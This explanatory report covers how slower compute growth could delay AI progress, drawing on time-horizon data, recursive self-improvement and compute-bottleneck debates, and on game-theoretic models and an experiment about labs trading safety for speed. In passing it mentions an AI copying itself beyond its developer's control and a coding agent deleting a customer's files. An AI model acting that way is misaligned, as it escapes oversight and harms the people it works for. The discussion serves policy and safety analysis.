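Whitfill's model starts from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. The time horizon Y depends only on this product:

Y = F(A × C).

A doubles when researchers find a method that gives the same result with half the compute. The speed at which they find such methods depends on E, the compute they have for experiments:

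dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

In this equation, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the main limit on progress. They consider this assumption plausible, and it keeps the mathematics simple.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so in the long run

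growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Two more assumptions complete the model. Compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, and a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

For OpenAI, the paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In the data from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

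This result implies slower progress than the one from Genewein and colleagues' figures, in which algorithms kept improving at the old rate after spending on hardware stopped growing. In Whitfill's model, a lab whose compute stopped growing would also find better algorithms more and more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption that γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences in horizon should come mostly from compute. When horizon was plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on straight lines with similar slopes, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, but adjusting for models trained on an inefficient amount of text removed part of this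 flattening and raised the figure to 95%. Two families are not much evidence, and the researchers do not call it decisive.

### The delays, with a worked example

The paper bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The paper assumes that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, an AI model reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

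A simpler slowdown shows why these delays are so long. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach about 12 hours by January 2027. If compute then grew 1.5-fold a year instead of about 3.3-fold, it would take three times as long to double. The horizon would double every 21 months instead of every seven, so each remaining doubling would take 14 months longer. METR counts a month as 167 working hours. The last row of the table assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which puts it two doublings behind.

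| Milestone | Doublings left in January 2027 | Date on the old trend | Date after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% reliability | 1.7 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | 2.0 years |
| One month, 50% reliability | 3.8 | Early 2029 | Mid-2033 | 4.4 years |
| One month, 80% reliability | 5.8 | Spring 2030 | Early 2037 | 6.7 years |

These delays are close to the paper's, although compute growth in the example slows earlier than in OpenAI's projection, and all at once. The delay is the number of doublings left multiplied by 14 months, so the hardest milestones are delayed the most. But if the shortage is temporary, for example if memory for AI chips is scarce for two years and growth then recovers, every later date moves back by a similar amount.

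The delays get longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, because each further doubling then takes more compute than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The estimate changes so much with a slight bend in the curve that it is better evidence that a slowdown could cause a delay of years than of how long the delay would be.

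### The trend since 2024

Whitfill's forecast extends the horizon's 2019–2025 growth rate, but growth has recently been faster. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
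| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which means 17-fold growth a year. The new tasks account for part of the change, but the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days even when measured on the old tasks.

If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would reach one month in January 2027, about a year before compute slows in OpenAI's projection. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of one month.

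Whether the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. If the cause was a shift of compute from pretraining to post-training, growth may fall back to the old rate, because labs can make that shift only once. If AI itself has been speeding up research, as METR concluded about Anthropic in October, then Whitfill's equation for algorithms leaves out an important effect.

METR can no longer measure the horizon well enough to settle this. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the collection takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

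Even shorter horizons are uncertain. In March METR (2026) explained that a statistical mistake had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the same post, METR tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, which cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. In the worked example, errors of this size matter less than the change in trend. If the 80% horizon is twice as long, one fewer doubling is needed, which removes 14 months of delay. If the 50% horizon is 35% shorter, the delay grows by about nine months.

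A one-month horizon is harder to interpret. METR (2026) points out that the tasks it uses to measure horizons are all self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. The tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. On visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which is five to seven doublings behind. If both kinds of skill improved at the old rate, visual computer use would trail software by three to four years. With a doubling time of 21 months, it would trail by nine to twelve years. A slowdown therefore delays AGI more under a broad definition, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, than under one that covers only programming.

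### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes the research feedback loop. When they add human researchers to it in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, but the number of AIs doing research can grow much faster. By the appendix's formula, if compute growth halved from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, research labour growing five- to sixfold a year would make up the whole loss.

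That formula assumes that more thinking can always replace some experiments. Critics of the feedback loop doubt this, because researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works. Economists often describe such limits with a formula that, for AI research, can be written as

speed of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Compute and labour both start at 1, their present level. If ρ is negative, progress requires both inputs, so with compute fixed, its speed can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however much labour a lab adds. Estimates for American manufacturing put ρ at about −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's speed. At −0.2 the cap is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000 times.

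Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that figures from factories are a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The figures also describe the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. An unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design smaller experiments, choose them better and stop the failing ones early, so he finds a sixfold cap implausible. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would not slow the loop much in its early stages.

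A critic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that a fixed stock of chips allows fewer such experiments as those models grow. Davidson replies that this has already been happening. For ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good point, but labs also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have hidden the effect. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, based mostly on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

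*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, the two can probably replace each other. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if they replace each other easily and 0 if they cannot do so at all. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was measured directly, but −0.10, effectively zero, when it was measured by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

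Neither number is very reliable. The study has 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab and in every year. Small changes to the analysis did not alter the results, so the disagreement comes from whether we count chips or large experiments, and we can't tell from these data which is right.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition is

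return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, so the condition holds if one extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%. A 15% increase in effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more index point. The cycle can then repeat without the gains shrinking.

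Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point, well below the 15% needed to meet the condition. At 15% per point, those 16 points would have made research about ten times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions.

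But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding AI's share of its research compute had risen 100-fold in six months. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but this doesn't meet the condition by itself either, because Anthropic's compute and staff were also growing. The loop can still speed up progress considerably even while it depends on more chips every year.

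AI may also be able to improve only part of the training process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limited bursts of progress, especially where a computer can check the result. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might therefore discover better algorithms faster than it could use them.

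Other researchers expect more progress from software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that it will compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into one.

AIs that do research run on chips, so a large cut in compute would reduce their number as well as the experiments they could run. In July 2026, simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model tested a 90% cut in a lab's research compute, spread evenly over experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, progress slowed about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times, so a stage of development that would have taken one year would take about six. The simulations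 held compute constant over time both with and without the cut. Progress slowed by less than tenfold because research effort fell by less than compute did. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast software is improving now.

In Whitfill's model, the same cut causes less delay if compute growth resumes. A lab that lost 90% of its compute and then grew it 3.3-fold a year again would eventually be about two years behind its old path. A permanently low level of compute delays AGI far more than a single setback does, even when AI does much of the research.

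These results suggest that a slowdown's effect depends heavily on when it starts. If compute growth slows before AI can do most of the research, the delay could be as long as Whitfill estimates. If AI can already do most of it, growth in research labour could offset much of the loss, at least until experiments limit progress. Anthropic's contracts allow roughly one more year of growth near the recent pace, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in about the same period. An error of a year in either date could change the estimated delay by several years.

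### Following with less compute

Chinese labs already work with less compute than they want, because American export controls restrict the advanced chips and memory they can buy. They have still adopted new methods quickly. DeepSeek reported its gains from reinforcement learning about four months after researchers first found good ways to train models to reason. That gap is much shorter than the delays in Whitfill's model, though one technique is weak evidence of how far apart the labs are overall, and DeepSeek may have begun its work earlier.

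That model can explain why a follower stays fairly close. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, though the uncertainty is large. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and access to the same algorithms could match today's best model in about 22 months without adding compute. If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the leader's, it would need about 11 months, and the lag would stay constant. If export controls made its compute grow more slowly than the leader's, the lag would lengthen every year.

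A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The better model's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like, so the follower needs fewer experiments and less expert feedback. Anthropic's prospectus describes some customers as breaking its terms of service, and some of them were probably distilling Claude.

The leader has no better model to copy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Many experiments fail, and a follower that learns which ones worked can skip the rest. If it could copy the whole method exactly, it would need only the final run, which is about a tenth of the compute.

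If Chinese labs are only a short way behind the frontier, that would therefore show that copying takes little compute, but not that the leading labs could keep up their pace with fewer chips. If compute growth slowed everywhere, the leaders would run fewer experiments and everyone else would have less to copy. Chinese labs might then catch up with the frontier even though AGI would be delayed for every lab.

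## Two models of labs that trade safety for speed

If rivals can copy a lab's methods within months, its lead is short, and it may lose that lead by spending time on precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety a team in this position would give up. Much of the later research on AI races builds on their model.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

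Each team in the model has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

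A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The score is capability minus safety, so the two are measured on the same scale. A capability lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. For example, if full precautions would take a lab ten months, a two-month lead counts as 0.2.

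Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower compares two expected payoffs:

overtake the leader: s − Δ

let the leader win: s × (1 − e).

Overtaking is better if s − Δ is greater than s − se, which means that s is greater than Δ/e. A leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race. It has no reason to choose less, because it wins anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. Therefore

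leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

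These percentages depend on the model's assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A milder assumption would lower all of them, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a leader can be more cautious when it is further ahead or when the teams care less about losing.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then assign each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ a lot, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know.

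| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

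The danger usually rises with the number of teams. When everyone knows every team's capability, it rises because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1) with n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the reason is different. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

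s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by planning to take risks.

There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If skill matters a lot, a win by a weak team becomes less likely as more teams join, so the risk in the last two rows falls from 3% to 1%.

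More information also tends to increase the danger. In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never worse off than teams that know more, because they can't tell when they are in a close race. Knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in most of the table, but it is safer in the first two rows, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate.

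This could be an argument for labs to keep their capabilities secret. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk. The exception is a very competitive race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. These models can't settle what labs should publish, because the effect of information depends too much on the details of each model.

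### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Teams in Armstrong's model face no resource limits, unlike real labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) therefore models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety spending lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but delays AGI.

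If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms have 50 units of resources each and put 60% into speed. Together they put 60 units into speed, and each has 20 left for safety. If ten firms have 10 units each and put 80% into speed, the total for speed rises to 80 and each firm has only 2 units left for safety. Each firm's smaller share for safety would matter less if the firms shared their safety research.

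When there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A made-up example shows the logic. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI has an expected value of

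0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20,

so a firm without rivals would leave it alone. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, at the same risk, a firm that stays out can expect −90. Building it first, at −20, is the better of two bad options.

UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to keep up. The executives could also have other motives, such as confidence that their own lab is the most careful.

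### When scarcity makes development slower and less safe

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in this model. Their effect on safety depends on the number of firms, and it reverses at the number where AGI's expected value for the firms turns negative.

| | More resources per firm | Fewer resources per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | AGI comes sooner and is safer | AGI comes later and is more dangerous |
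| Many firms | AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous | AGI comes later and is safer |

"Safer" here means a lower chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. When there are few firms, extra resources let each one invest in safety as well as capability. When there are many, each firm presumably expects its rivals to use their extra resources to go faster, so it does the same.

This result connects the supply of chips and money to the race. If only a few firms are racing, a shortage of memory chips can make AGI more dangerous when it comes, even though the shortage also delays it. That would fit the earlier concern that managers cut safety experiments first when chips are expensive.

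It is unclear which row of the table describes the frontier labs. The dividing line between the rows depends on both the number of firms and what they expect from AGI. Labs confident in their safety work would expect to gain from AGI, which fits the first row. Labs whose leaders see a large chance of extinction may belong in the second.

A chip shortage could also drive weaker labs out of the race. The remaining labs might then become more careful, even though each had fewer chips than it wanted. A delay can be useful even if AGI is somewhat more dangerous when it arrives, because governments and outside researchers have more time to prepare.

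Limiting chips is therefore an unreliable safety policy in this model. Dziuda favours having governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, because it could make private firms more cautious. In practice, such a project might come under pressure to win, especially if the government saw itself as racing another country.

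### What expensive compute does to safety

Jensen and colleagues asked a similar question about the price of compute. In their model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ.

Safety here means the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

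If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). For example, a firm might have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, with α = β = 0.5. Doubling both raises that chance to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 86% if θ is 2, because the system then becomes more capable faster than the firm can make it safe.

Jensen and colleagues find that when firms are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values, and the pattern held in those they tested, but they didn't prove it.

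By this reasoning, the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 made labs more careful only if safety gets harder quickly as AI improves. There is little evidence on whether it does. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew. This finding is mildly encouraging, but it is about the chatbots of 2022, and avoiding rude or dangerous answers is a different problem from controlling an agent that works alone for days.

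Whether scarce compute makes AI safer depends on the technology in this model and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Both factors could matter at once. Neither model supports a general rule that scarcity improves safety.

A supplier could also charge firms different prices, as could the cloud companies that invest in some labs and compete with others. If one firm gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't compete, and it can be very safe. A smaller discount may reduce overall safety, because the rivals can still win by cutting corners on safety, so they do, and the favoured firm may not be able to make up for the added risk.

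Giving the discount to a firm that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals also often reduces overall safety. Supporting one that is much more careful usually helps, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster. An investor who backs a lab for its caution therefore needs to know how much more careful it is than its competitors, and how they will react.

Jensen and colleagues assume that a firm with a secure lead has no reason to hurry. A real lab with no serious competitor might still want AGI quickly, for profit or because its leaders expect great benefits from it.

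### How much is it worth to be first?

In all these models, the winner ends up much better off than the losers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They write mainly about the United States and China, but most of their argument applies to companies too. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race, so whoever leads this year has to go on competing next year.

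Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the method quiet, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. A lab that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but Arbel and Tokson attribute this to manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy than software.

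In Armstrong's terms, they say that enmity should be low. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety, so the lab whose full precautions take ten months would need to be only one month ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. The first mover's advantage may be modest, and a disaster could damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

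There are also reasons to expect a lead to last. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a lab with more users collects more data to improve its models, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. The research feedback loop may also help a leading lab pull further ahead. RAND calls a lead that reinforces itself through such feedback a "decisive economic advantage".

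Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself might be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has sped up Anthropic's research considerably, yet OpenAI still seems to have had the better models in the third quarter of 2026.

Showing that the prize is small would not end the race unless the labs believed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume only that firms *believe* being first is enormously valuable. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this problem and warn that talk of a race can create one, since each side takes the other's investment as a reason to invest more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be overestimated.

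### A catastrophe that hits every firm

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make firms stop, because a catastrophe that hits everyone harms a firm equally whoever causes it. In the made-up example above, building AGI first was worth −20 and letting a rival build it was worth −90, a difference of 70. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3,000 instead of 300, the values become −830 and −900. The difference is still 70, so the firm still races.

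This depends on two assumptions. One is that the risk is the same whoever builds AGI. Suppose instead that a firm thinks its own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30% chance. Being first is then worth 150 more than being second if the catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, and 690 more if the loss would be 3,000. A firm that believes it is the careful one therefore has more reason to hurry when a catastrophe would be worse. If several firms each believe they are the careful one, most of them must be wrong.

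The other assumption is that the rival will go ahead regardless. If each firm would hold back as long as the other did, each would be choosing between a payoff of 0 for restraint and a negative payoff for racing, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen the case for restraint. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes firms that have not yet started racing, while his describes a race already under way. Any attempt to slow down together then faces the problem that it depends largely on whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped.

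Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for the winner to share enough of the prize that coming second would no longer be so bad. The second is to make a firm pay for any disaster it causes, which would affect its decision because the payment would fall on that firm alone. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect the money after human extinction, but he thinks the threat would still deter careless releases, because firms can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

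He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain the same. This prediction is easier to test than most claims in the theory, since outsiders can partly see how a lab behaves after a serious incident.

### Safety that customers pay for

Every model so far assumes that safety work slows a lab down, but some safety work also improves the product. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and hard to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety. Jensen and colleagues allow for such cases with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that was fast but dangerous.

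The argument holds for failures that customers notice. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of a hundred, a large customer will find out within days. But if a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, its customers will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and a rival that skipped the relevant tests will look just as safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes for this reason that frontier labs neglect research on catastrophic risks even though they invest in preventing ordinary accidents. Competition may make everyday AI products more reliable while reducing efforts to prevent the worst outcomes.

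### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms slower. Choi and colleagues model two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release shows whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar technology, the other firm also learns something about its own system.

A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its owner a liability, L. Suppose the chance that a system is unsafe is 40% and L is 2. Releasing it now has an immediate expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so if private tests are perfect, the firms would do best together by waiting. But a firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the later market. If the two systems are always either both safe or both unsafe, and later profits count as much as present ones, the gain from going first is

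0.6 × (first mover's market share − 0.5).

| First mover's later share | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.15 | Both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects |
| 90% | 0.24 | Both rush |

In the middle row, each firm would be content to wait but releases early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If both release early, they share the early market and each also bears only half of the immediate expected loss of 0.2, so a gain of 0.15 can be enough to make early release worthwhile.

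If private tests are less reliable, firms may wait so long that they reduce their own profits. In one example, the tests catch 75% of unsafe systems, the chance that a system is unsafe is 44%, and the first mover's later share is 60%. A firm that releases alone can expect to earn about 0.02, while its rival waits, learns from the release and earns 0.22. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn about 0.09 each, although their combined profit would be higher if one of them released.

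Waiting may be good for everyone else even when it is bad for the firms, because a firm bears only part of the harm its system causes. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best if neither firm releases early.

Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less reasonable for an AI that copies itself beyond its developer's control. A firm can learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure, so the incentive to wait is weakest for the disasters Armstrong and Tan have in mind.

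## An experiment on safe and unsafe choices in a simulated race

Formal models of AI races show what firms would do if they calculated their interests correctly, but real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple race and recorded when they took risks.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the danger was greater, and a player's general taste for gambling to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings behind the paper's title come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards, so those findings are less reliable.

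### The players and the rules

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The players' average age was about 28, and 44% of them were South African. Those who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus winnings of up to £5.

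Each player played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

Each round also paid a few points, worth 2 pence each. Two safe moves earned each player 1 point, and two unsafe moves earned each 2 points. If the moves differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 points, or £2, and tied players split it. But unsafe moves put the winner's earnings at risk:

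chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of the player's moves that were unsafe.

A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers did not and kept their points from the rounds. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Here is a made-up race between Anna and Ben with a maximum risk of 60%.

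| Round | Anna's move | Ben's move | Anna's total steps | Ben's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The race ends after round 6 and Ben wins. He has 10.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize, worth £2.21 in total. Four of his six moves were unsafe, so he has a 40% chance of losing it all, and his expected earnings are about 66 points. Anna keeps her 8.6 points, or 17 pence.

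Ben was already ahead before the last round. If he had played safe, Anna would have drawn level, and he would have had 59 points with a 30% chance of losing them, worth about 41 on average. The extra risk was therefore worth taking. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it would have been worth taking, because the unsafe choice would have been worth about 44 points and the safe one about 32.

Over a whole race, though, both players could do better by avoiding this contest. The table gives a player's expected points in an average race.

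| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so unsafe play in that group isn't evidence that competition pushes people into a bad outcome. At 60% and 90%, two players who both play unsafely lose a lot by doing so.

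### How people played

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. In a comparison the researchers had registered in advance, choices at the two higher risk levels differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. This is surprising because raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the expected earnings of two unsafe players by three quarters.

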